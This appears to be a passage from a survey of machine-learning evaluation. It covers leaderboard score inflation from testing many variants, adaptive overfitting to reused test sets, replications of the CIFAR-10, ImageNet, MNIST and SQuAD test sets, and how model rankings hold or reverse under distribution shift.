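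*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much luck could affect a score by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that this difference is ordinary noise, since each score has error bars of about 20 points. But a company that published only the higher score would still gain four places. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap of a little over two standard errors, which probably reflects some real difference in quality.

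Singh and colleagues disagree with LMArena about how much a company gains from testing many variants. They simulated the effect, but report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and so provides no evidence about the real site. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

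The best-of-k calculation supports an estimate of that size. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. The error bars on Cohere's models are wider and imply a standard error of about 10 points, so the best of 27 would score about 20 points too high. LMArena is right that luck alone is an implausible explanation for 100 points, but 20 points is more than enough to change ranks.

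Part of the disagreement is about what counts as inflation. If the variants really differ, testing 27 of them also helps a company find one that voters like better. LMArena considers this a proper use of a benchmark. Singh and colleagues object that a rival with one submission doesn't get this chance. They recommend publishing every score and limiting the number of private variants. LMArena replies that any company may test several variants, subject to capacity, and that it has helped Cohere test nine.

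New votes can correct the part of a score that came from luck, since they played no role in choosing which variant to release. Under the policy LMArena adopted in May 2025, if a company tested more than ten variants in parallel, the model's score is provisional until it has received 2,000 new votes after release. However, if the old votes still count towards the score, adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones only halves the inflation.

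New votes do not help if the tested variant differs from the one released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes the operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference. Since at least April 2026, Arena, as the site is now called, has required companies to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested.

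### Why ordinary tuning does less harm

The boosting attack gains ten points with 400 submissions, but Roelofs and colleagues found gaps of a point or less in most Kaggle contests with thousands of submissions. Blum and Hardt suggest that many developers unknowingly behave like the Ladder, checking only whether a new model is clearly better than the previous best and ignoring all other scores. Such developers get very little information from the test set. More generally, a developer whose strategy fits a short description cannot overfit much. This argument does not apply to developers who keep changes that improve the score by only a few thousandths of a point, or who combine many models according to their scores.

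Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) give a different reason in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*: candidate models tend to make the same mistakes. They compared 66 image classifiers on the 50,000 images used to test models on ImageNet. On average, two models agreed on 85% of the images. Models with the same accuracies but independent errors would have agreed on 62%.

Similarity matters because only disagreements can separate two models' scores. If k equally accurate models agree on a share A of the items, the winner's score exceeds the average score by about

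√((1 − A) × ln k / n).

Raising A from 0.62 to 0.85 cuts this overestimate by more than a third. The best score among 1,000 such models on ImageNet would be about 0.4 points too high instead of 0.6. The overestimate is therefore small mainly because the test set is large, and similarity between the models reduces it further. The random vectors in the boosting attack, by contrast, agree with one another on only half the items.

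Because inflation grows so slowly with k, even a modest cut in inflation lets a developer test many more models. Mania and colleagues calculated how many models a developer could test on ImageNet and still be 95% sure that every score was within one point of the truth. The standard calculation gives about 257,000, and allowing for similarity between models gives about four times as many. The number rises to 100 million if some images are easy for every model and errors on the rest are independent. Those errors are not quite independent, since all 66 models got the same 4.7% of images wrong, but Mania and colleagues think the shared errors make their figure too cautious.

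All of these numbers apply to a developer who fixed the list of models before seeing any scores. If the developer reacts to scores, the proof also requires that a fairly small set of similar models can represent every model the developer might have built after any possible series of scores. Mania and colleagues did not test this directly. The nearest evidence is an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10, which reacted to scores but still produced similar candidates. Twenty candidates chosen at random agreed on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% if models of their accuracy made independent errors.

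The number of classes also affects how quickly repeated submissions inflate a score. Learning that a label is wrong reveals the right one when there are two classes, but rules out only one possibility when there are 1,000, and a bad vector can no longer be flipped into a good one. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved that with m classes and a modest number of submissions, the same inflation takes at least about m times as many submissions as in the binary case, up to logarithmic factors. In their simulations, the number needed rose slightly faster than m. They left open exactly how much overfitting is possible, which *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later resolved.

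Schneider and colleagues found less overtuning on tasks with many classes and consider this consistent with the theory. But the choice of metric may partly explain the difference. In the collections where they saw the pattern, the two-class tasks used a ranking score (AUC) and the others used a penalty for confident errors. In their closer analysis, overtuning was also less severe with that penalty when every task had two classes.

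The proof also assumes that the attacker starts with no idea which label is right, which is never true of a developer with a working model. Feldman and colleagues tested how much a good model weakens the protection by attacking ImageNet using a standard classifier that was 75.1% accurate. When they started from its predicted probabilities, 5,200 submissions raised accuracy by only 0.42 points. When they attacked only the 10,000 images on which the classifier was least confident, the gain rose to 1.44 points. When they also limited each guess to the classifier's top two answers, the gain reached 3.0 points.

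For the images in doubt, the 1,000-class benchmark had effectively become a two-class one. Even so, the gain of 3.0 points is much less than the roughly ten points that 5,200 random vectors would gain on a two-class test set of the same size. It also required thousands of submissions designed to produce it, which a developer is unlikely to make by accident.

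## New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Most papers that report ImageNet scores use the validation set rather than the test set. The standard version of the benchmark has 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 classes. The organisers never released the test labels and limited how many test scores a team could request. The validation labels are public, so anyone can use them without limit. As Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, researchers tune their models on the validation images and also report results on them. Researchers have therefore used these images as a test set for years, with nothing to prevent adaptive overfitting.

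A Kaggle contest has a private split that reveals overfitting to the public leaderboard. ImageNet had no equivalent, so Recht and colleagues built one by repeating the original process of collecting and labelling images. They did the same for CIFAR-10, which has a proper test set, but researchers had been tuning on that too for almost ten years.

### Repeating the collection

CIFAR-10's images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures sorted by search keyword, such as "stealth bomber" for airplanes. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword so that the new set would have the same mix of keywords. One of them picked new images by following the instructions given to the original student labellers, and another removed unclear ones. After discarding near-duplicates of existing images, they had a test set of 2,000 images.

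The 208,145 candidate images for the new ImageNet test set came from Flickr, the source of nearly all the validation images, and were mostly from the year after ImageNet's collection ended. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 48 images at a time and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image. The share who selected it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how clearly it shows the class.

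The workers also judged some of the old validation images, so Recht and colleagues could draw ten new images per class with about the same distribution of selection frequencies as the old ones. They checked all 10,000 images by hand and ran no classifier on them until the set was final.

### Lower scores in nearly the same order

They then tested 34 models on CIFAR-10 and 67 on ImageNet. A few of the results:

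| Model | Old images | New images | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 83.3% | 67.9% | 34 | 34 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model lost accuracy. The drops ranged from 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and from 10 to 14 points for neural networks on ImageNet, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. But the order barely changed, and a straight line predicted the new scores well from the old ones:

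CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

The slope of new accuracy against old accuracy is above one for both datasets, so differences between models were larger on the new test sets. Two CIFAR-10 models one point apart on the old images were typically 1.7 points apart on the new ones. The model that scored higher on the old images usually scored higher on the new ones too.

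### From the slope to a cause

Let D be the imaginary unlimited supply of images that the old test set came from, and D′ the supply behind the new one. Recht and colleagues split a model's drop into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − accuracy on D) + (accuracy on D − accuracy on D′) + (accuracy on D′ − new score).

The first part is mainly adaptive overfitting, the second is distribution shift, and the third is sampling noise in the new set. Noise can be ruled out as the main cause because, with 10,000 images, a 95% confidence interval extends at most one percentage point either way, and a 99.99% interval only two.

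Recht and colleagues compared models from different years to test whether overfitting or harder images explained the rest of the drop in accuracy. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images, so if overfitting were the cause, their gains over earlier models should have been smaller on the new images. The gains did not shrink on either benchmark, and on CIFAR-10 the best models lost the least accuracy. They therefore concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

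The missing flattening is good evidence, but a slope above one adds little to it, because harder images produce such a slope by themselves. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill. If difficulty follows a normal distribution, then

new accuracy = Φ(u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Harder images make v negative, and u is 1 if difficulty varies equally in both sets.

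If u is 1 and v is just large enough to lower VGG's accuracy from 93.0% to 84.9%, the formula predicts 95.5% for the best CIFAR-10 model, which is its actual score, and 69.9% for the worst, which actually scored 67.9%. The slope between these two predictions is 1.7. A classifier near 100% has few images that it only barely classifies correctly, so it loses less accuracy when all the images get harder. Without overfitting, we should therefore expect a slope of about 1.7 on CIFAR-10 rather than 1, which matches the observed slope.

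On ImageNet, the same calculation based on ResNet-152 predicts a slope of 1.13 between AlexNet and PNASNet, while their actual scores give 1.07. The shortfall is less than two points of PNASNet's 26-point lead. Slight overfitting or more variation in difficulty among the new images could explain it.

Recht and colleagues also concede that overfitting might have inflated every score by the same amount, which would leave the line straight. Their cross-validation results are better evidence against this possibility than the slope. They moved the old test images into the training data, held out some former training images instead, and retrained. If researchers had fitted their designs to the old test images, accuracy should have been lower on the newly held-out images. VGG scored 93.5% to 94.0% on five such sets, compared with 93.6% on the old test set. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet gave a similar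 result. The check is imperfect because researchers also choose designs that fit the training images well.

### Which images count as clear enough

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues had direct evidence that the choice of images matters. They built two more test sets from the same candidates, using images that more workers had selected:

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
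|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets have correct labels, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between them. That is about as large as the accuracy range across all the neural networks tested, apart from AlexNet and networks built to match it. The table doesn't explain why accuracy was 12 points lower on the matched set than on the old validation set. The old images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the matched set should have been slightly easier.

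The evidence that the new images are harder is weaker for CIFAR-10, and consists mostly of ruling out other causes. Nine graduate students labelled the images that models classified least accurately, and on average scored 0.8 points higher on the new ones than on the old. A network trained to tell old images from new was right at most 53.1% of the time. Adding half of the new images to the training data raised a VGG network's accuracy on the rest by at most 0.5 points. Neither people nor networks could easily detect what makes the new images harder for classifiers. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a second replication, CIFAR-10.2, as a distribution shift caused by how human annotators filtered the images. Recht and colleagues also favour this explanation.

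### How noisy ratings made the new images harder

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains most of the accuracy drop on the new ImageNet test set. Each image's selection frequency was measured with only about ten workers, so it is a noisy estimate of the true frequency. Matching the new set to the original on these estimates makes the new set harder, even if the noise is as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it.

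Suppose there are only two kinds of image: clear ones, which 90% of all workers would select, and doubtful ones, which 60% would select. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their images, so 80% of them are clear, compared with 30% of the unfiltered Flickr candidates. Now take only the images that exactly eight out of ten workers selected. A clear image gets this result with probability 0.19 and a doubtful one with probability 0.12, which gives:

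| Source | Clear images overall | Clear images among those with 8 of 10 votes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80% | 87% |
| Flickr candidates | 30% | 41% |

Replacing an ImageNet image with a Flickr image that got the same number of votes often means swapping a clear image for a doubtful one. Because the original votes are the same for both images, detecting the difference requires new votes.

Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set's two-point advantage became a deficit of more than four points. They then reweighted the images by the new votes to estimate how models would have done on new images that truly matched the old ones. This cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even 40 votes per image are slightly noisy, and correcting for that noise with a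 statistical model reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

The exact size of the correction depends on that model, and Recht and colleagues' original data are too sparse to confirm the size. But those data show the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop grew from about 12 points to 14, as expected if noise is responsible.

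This correction supports the view that the new images were harder, but it weakens the argument from the slope. In Engstrom and colleagues' analysis, it lowers the ImageNet slope from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. Recht and colleagues' model of skill and difficulty predicts this fall, because a smaller difference in difficulty brings the expected slope closer to one. The lower end of the corrected interval is 0.92, so about two points of PNASNet's 26-point lead over AlexNet might not carry over to new images. The remaining drop of 3.6 points could come from distribution shift, overfitting or both, and Engstrom and colleagues say they cannot separate the two. They suspect that further flaws in the matching explain some of the drop.

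### Closely matched models

As on the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard, a nearly unchanged overall order says little about models with close scores. Recht and colleagues published every model's rank on both sets, which makes it possible to count the reversals:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs that changed order | 25 of 561 (4.5%) | 39 of 2,211 (1.8%) |
| Neighbours in the old ranking that changed order | 9 of 33 (27%) | 18 of 66 (27%) |
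| Largest old lead that was reversed | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |

More than a quarter of neighbouring pairs in the old ranking changed order, compared with the half we would expect if the ranking were useless for telling neighbours apart.

Sampling noise is enough to explain these reversals on ImageNet. Mania and colleagues found that two models agree on 85% of images on average. At that level of agreement, a model needs a lead of about 0.7 points on the 50,000 old images to have a 95% chance of also leading on the 10,000 new ones. The largest lead that reversed was about that size.

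The reversals also had very little effect on the accuracy of the model a developer would choose. The top four ImageNet models scored between 82.5% and 82.9% on the old images, and the fourth came first on the new ones. But all four scored 72.1% or 72.2% on the new images, so a developer who picked the old leader would have had a selection gap of less than 0.1 points.

### The lost MNIST digits

Recht and colleagues wished that the makers of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had kept part of their original data hidden for later checks. MNIST has something close to this by accident. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits in the 1990s but distributed only 10,000, and the rest were lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the other 50,000 from the archive that the digits came from. They then compared error rates on the two parts:

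| Model | Familiar 10,000 digits | Recovered 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best model tested | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every model made slightly more errors on the recovered digits. Twenty-five years of tuning on the familiar digits could have inflated all the scores a little, but those digits may also be slightly easier, since nearly half of them came from only 48 people with neat handwriting. The error rate rose even for k-nearest neighbours, which has so few settings that tuning them could cause little overfitting.

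The models ranked nearly the same on the recovered digits as on the familiar ones, and the best model stayed the best. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 swapped places, but their scores had differed by only four digits in 10,000. The best size for a simple network also changed, from 700 hidden units on the familiar digits to 1,100 on the recovered ones, but no size from 300 to 1,100 was significantly better than another.

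Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable ranking to pairing, meaning that the classifiers are compared on the same test examples. Suppose one classifier gets 200 of 10,000 digits wrong and another gets 170 wrong, with 40 errors that only the first makes and 10 that only the second makes. The second classifier's lead would remain significant at the 5% level even if it were one of 4,545 such comparisons. By contrast, after only 50 experiments, the margin of error on the first classifier's 2% error rate is half a percentage point, which is more than the 0.3-point difference between the two. Researchers can therefore still use a reused test set to identify the better model long after its scores have become unreliable. Like Mania and colleagues' estimates, though, this calculation assumes that the comparisons were fixed in advance.

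### A new SQuAD test set

Miller and colleagues ran the same kind of test for reading comprehension. They took 48 new Wikipedia articles from the list used for SQuAD, had crowdworkers write 7,938 questions under nearly the same instructions, and evaluated over 100 models from the SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard on them. Scores differed from the original test scores by only 1.5 F1 points on average, and the original scores explained 99% of the variation in the new ones.

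The slope was 0.92, so stronger models lost more. BiDAF, an early model, dropped by 0.7 points, and XLNet, the leader, dropped by 2.7. The new questions probably have more answers that are open to dispute, which limits the best models most. Miller and colleagues answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, and their average also fell by 2.7 points, from 95.1 to 92.4, although people cannot have overfitted to the old questions. Without this comparison, the models' drops could have looked like a sign of overfitting, by the reasoning that Recht and colleagues applied to images.

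Most models moved only a few places. XLNet stayed first, the second-place model fell to fourth, and one in the middle of the table fell from 62nd to 71st.

### Do ImageNet rankings still hold?

Many researchers now treat the findings of these replications as settled. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites Recht and colleagues for the "remarkably consistent" order of ImageNet models on new data. It attributes a similar finding about rank order to the Kaggle study by Roelofs and colleagues, although they deliberately left changes in rank out of that study.

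Classifiers mostly keep the same broad order in recent tests. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reviews newer alternatives to ImageNet, such as LAIONet and ImageNot, and reports large drops in accuracy but stable rankings. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) reports that accuracy on two other image sets correlated with ImageNet accuracy at 0.76 and 0.87. These correlations are clearly lower than those in the close replications, but still high enough to separate strong classifiers from weak ones.

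About 20% of ImageNet images have more than one plausible label, according to an estimate cited in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) keeps the validation images but scores models against more careful labels, called ReaL. Among weaker models, higher accuracy on the original labels went with higher accuracy on the ReaL labels. This relationship weakened among the best models, several of which agreed with the ReaL labels more often than the original labels did. Some of the later progress on ImageNet may therefore come from models learning quirks of the original labels. Recht and colleagues could easily have missed this, because they used the same labelling procedure for their new images.

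*Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) looks at models that learn mainly from unlabelled images, a field in which new methods often outperform others by small margins. The models' ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with their accuracy on both Recht and colleagues' new images and the ReaL labels, with only minor changes in rank. The correlation fell to about 0.6 on artistic renditions, sketches and deliberately difficult photographs.

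## Test data from a different source than the development data

Recht and colleagues copied the original collection process as closely as they could, so their new images were very similar to the old ones. Many developers face a bigger change. A company may train and tune a model on tissue slides from a few hospitals and then sell it to other hospitals, where staff stain and scan slides differently. If every model loses accuracy for the same reasons, developers can still use the development set to choose the best one. That choice can be badly wrong when some models rely on a feature of the development data that is missing or misleading in the new data.

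### Tumour detection at a new hospital

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets to test models on new places, times or groups of people. One of them, Camelyon17, has about 450,000 small image patches from 50 slides of lymph-node tissue, with ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. A model must decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue. This is true of half the patches, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

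Three hospitals supply the training patches. There are two validation sets, one with other patches from the same slides and one from a fourth hospital. The test patches come from a fifth hospital, which Koh and colleagues chose because its patches look the most distinctive. They trained one network design with four methods, using ten seeds for each. Ordinary training minimises the average error, while the other three methods use the hospital labels to look for a model that works consistently across hospitals. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across seeds in parentheses:

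| Training method | Validation, training hospitals | Validation, fourth hospital | Test, fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2% (5.2) | 84.9% (3.1) | 70.3% (6.4) |
| Group DRO | 93.7% (5.2) | 85.5% (2.2) | 68.4% (7.3) |
| IRM | 91.6% (7.7) | 86.2% (1.4) | 64.2% (8.1) |
| CORAL | 95.4% (3.6) | 86.2% (1.4) | 59.5% (7.7) |

Ordinary training came last at the fourth hospital and first at the fifth. CORAL led or tied for the lead on both validation sets but came last on the test set. Its validation leads over ordinary training were about one standard error, so a careful developer would have called the two methods tied. On the test set, however, CORAL trailed ordinary training by 10.8 points, more than three standard errors, and a developer could not have foreseen this from either validation set.

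When Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training data, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the difficulty of the patches does not fully explain the lower figure.

Individual runs of the same method also had very different test scores. In one version of the experiment, Koh and colleagues tuned the ordinary models on patches from the training hospitals. The ten runs averaged 98.7% on patches from those hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but their test scores had a standard deviation of 4.9 points. Jordan found that, without a shift, runs with lucky scores were hardly better than the rest. Here some runs are much better at the fifth hospital, since sampling noise on 85,054 shared patches is far too small to explain the spread. Koh and colleagues conclude that good models exist but that developers cannot reliably identify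 them from the training and validation data. They ask for ten seeds in every leaderboard submission for this task, instead of the usual three.

*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reproduces the drop with a new run of the same design, which scored 96.6% on validation patches from the training hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% at the two other hospitals. Other designs can also show a drop. In *Accuracy on the Line*, models of many kinds with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at the new one. Averaging ten runs of each model did not remove this variation, but strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced it considerably.

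### One hundred copies of BERT

A language task shows more clearly what the validation set can miss. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

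All 100 copies of the model scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's 9,815 development items. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the items. At that rate of agreement, chance alone would spread the scores of 100 equally good copies over nearly one percentage point, so the development set showed almost no difference between the copies beyond chance.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose three shortcuts that models trained on MNLI are likely to learn. Each shortcut is a reason to answer that the first sentence implies the second:

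- The second sentence uses only words from the first. This fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".
- The second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- The second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

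HANS also contains pairs for which the shortcuts give the right answer, and every copy scored at least 93% on those. The next table covers the pairs for which the shortcuts give the wrong answer. HANS has only two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Shortcut | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Unbroken run of words | 1% | 5% | 14% |
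| Complete grammatical unit | 3% | 13% | 24% |

Most copies did far worse than guessing, so they were evidently using the shortcuts. They differed mainly in how strictly they followed the first shortcut. On pairs that swap subject and object, like the doctor and the lawyer, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. *BERTs of a feather* suggests that training can end in many solutions that fit MNLI equally well. A later paper, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. It describes two groups among the 100 copies, one that uses sentence structure and one that treats a sentence more like an unordered collection of words. The two groups lie in separate basins, which are regions of low training error, with a barrier of higher error between them.

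HANS is a harsh test because its designers chose sentences to defeat shortcuts they already suspected models of taking. Few users would submit so many sentences with the subject and object swapped. But a developer who needed a model to understand who did what to whom could not have used the MNLI scores to choose among these copies.

### How a shortcut reverses a lead

The copies of BERT were tied on familiar data, but a worse model can even score higher there than a better one if it relies on a shortcut. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that must tell cows from camels. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, the model may learn to recognise the background instead of the animal.

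Suppose model A uses both the animal and the background, and model B uses only the animal (the numbers are invented):

| Photograph | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 96% | 88% |
| Unusual background | 56% | 88% |

If a share m of the photographs have the usual background, A's accuracy is

0.96m + 0.56(1 − m) = 0.56 + 0.40m,

while B's is always 0.88. The models tie at m = 0.8.

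| Data | Usual backgrounds | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development set | 90% | 92% | 88% | +4 |
| Slightly shifted test set | 85% | 90% | 88% | +2 |
| Strongly shifted test set | 50% | 76% | 88% | −12 |

A larger development set would not help. A really is better on photographs like those in the development set, so adding more of them would only make the developer more confident in A.

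However, A trails B by 32 points on the one-tenth of development photographs that have unusual backgrounds. A developer who scored these photographs separately would see the danger before deployment.

### When the order survives

Despite these failures, broad evidence suggests that model rankings usually hold when the data shifts. *Accuracy on the Line* trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and scored each on data like its training data and on shifted data.

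They plotted the scores on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches differences near 100%, where a gain of one percentage point removes a large share of the remaining errors. On these axes the models fell close to a straight line, as Recht and colleagues' model of skill and difficulty predicts.

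If the line slopes upwards and the models lie exactly on it, the better model on familiar data is also better on shifted data, however far both scores fall. R² is the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line accounts for:

| Familiar data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Replication (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
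| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line relating accuracy on the development source to accuracy on the new source. On datasets with this pattern, tuning a model for higher accuracy on the development source also improves its accuracy on the new source.

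The last row deserves more caution than the rest. If the transformed scores are roughly normal, an R² of 0.984 means about 4% of model pairs change order, while 0.536 means about 24% do. Most of those reversals are probably between models with close scores, as on the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard.

*Accuracy on the Line* also gives a simplified theory of why a line appears. It models two classes as round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions. The shift rescales the clouds and moves their centres in a random direction. When d is large, this direction is almost perpendicular to the one any given linear classifier uses to separate the classes, so the move has very little effect on the classifier's accuracy. The rescaling affects all classifiers in the same predictable way. The classifiers' distance from the line is therefore at most of the order of 1/√d.

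The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifiers. Changing the backgrounds behind cows and camels violates this condition because it alters the feature that model A uses. HANS, by design, violates it too.

The theory also requires the clouds of data points to keep their shape, and an experiment with CIFAR-10 supports this. When the researchers added random noise of equal strength in every direction, the R² of the linear fit was only 0.44. When the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images, the R² was 0.93. The researchers list noise of equal strength in every direction, Camelyon17 and another version of the wildlife task as exceptions to the linear trend.

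### When the trend reverses

On Camelyon17, higher accuracy at the training hospitals can even accompany lower accuracy at a new one. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained only the last layer of ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained with different seeds. They retrained each for one to ten epochs and with ten seeds. For nearly every network, more epochs slightly raised accuracy at the training hospitals and lowered it at the new one.

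Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such reversals because of the models they compared. When Teney and colleagues pooled the ten networks and kept only the versions with ten epochs of retraining, the reversal disappeared. The remaining models had nearly equal scores on familiar data but very different scores on shifted data. A study that keeps only models with top validation scores can miss reversals for the same reason, because it excludes models that give up some accuracy on familiar data for better results on other data.

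To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features. Among these, accuracy at the new hospital often rose with accuracy on familiar data up to a point and then fell. This shows that such models exist, but not that a developer is likely to be choosing among them, since few developers would train models this way. But the team also found reversals of varying strength on four of five other datasets, using standard training methods. On one of these, Waterbirds, which has photographs with altered backgrounds, stopping training at the best score on familiar data often meant missing the best score on shifted data.

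Teney and colleagues accept that nobody knows how common such cases are. Their Camelyon17 results are mostly about when to stop training, and the ordinary models' scores on familiar data varied very little. These results are compatible with a straight-line relationship across thousands of models of widely different quality. The practical disagreement is over whether developers can rely on accuracy on familiar data alone, as they could if that relationship held. Teney and colleagues recommend tracking results on several distributions, which seems right because a developer cannot tell in advance which pattern a new task will follow.

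A line fitted to a whole test set can also hide subsets in which the trend reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched common benchmarks for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse, and found some that made up more than half of the shifted test set. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second.

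The cow and camel example has the same structure. On the slightly shifted test set, A leads by two points overall but trails by 32 on photographs with unusual backgrounds. But a search for reversals will find some by chance, so the size of a subset is weak evidence by itself. It matters more that Salaudeen and colleagues describe their subsets as semantically coherent, meaning the items in each have something recognisable in common.

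*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) argues that the line appears because popular benchmarks lack the shifts that make shortcuts harmful. If so, they are poor tests of whether a model avoids shortcuts. The line still describes some shifts that real users face, such as satellite images from later years and photographs from other cameras. Whether a developer should expect it to hold depends on whether deployment will break the association between a shortcut and the right answer, which can't be determined from a correlation on someone else's benchmark.

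The type of shift also matters. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) found that accuracy on data from the development source was the best predictor of accuracy on corrupted versions of the same images, but a weak and inconsistent predictor when the shifted data contained different classes. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to make the correlation between accuracy on the development source and accuracy on shifted data negative.

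### Which development set to use

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared three rules for choosing a model that must work in a new domain, such as a new hospital or a new style of picture. They built a test suite called DomainBed with seven image datasets and nine training methods. For each method they drew 20 random settings and chose among the results by one of these rules:

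- **Training domains:** they set aside part of every training domain and choose the model with the best score on the combined data. This assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones.
- **Held-out domain:** they train with one training domain left out, score the model on it, repeat this for each domain and average. The best settings then get a final training run on all the domains. This assumes that old and new domains are draws from the same population of domains.
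- **Test domain:** they choose the model with the best score on labelled data from the new domain itself.

The table gives test accuracy for ordinary training. Colored MNIST consists of coloured digits, and Terra Incognita of wildlife photographs from different locations.

| Selection rule | Average of seven datasets | Colored MNIST | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0% | 52.0% | 47.2% |
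| Held-out domain | 63.8% | 34.2% | 46.2% |
| Test domain | 68.9% | 58.5% | 52.7% |

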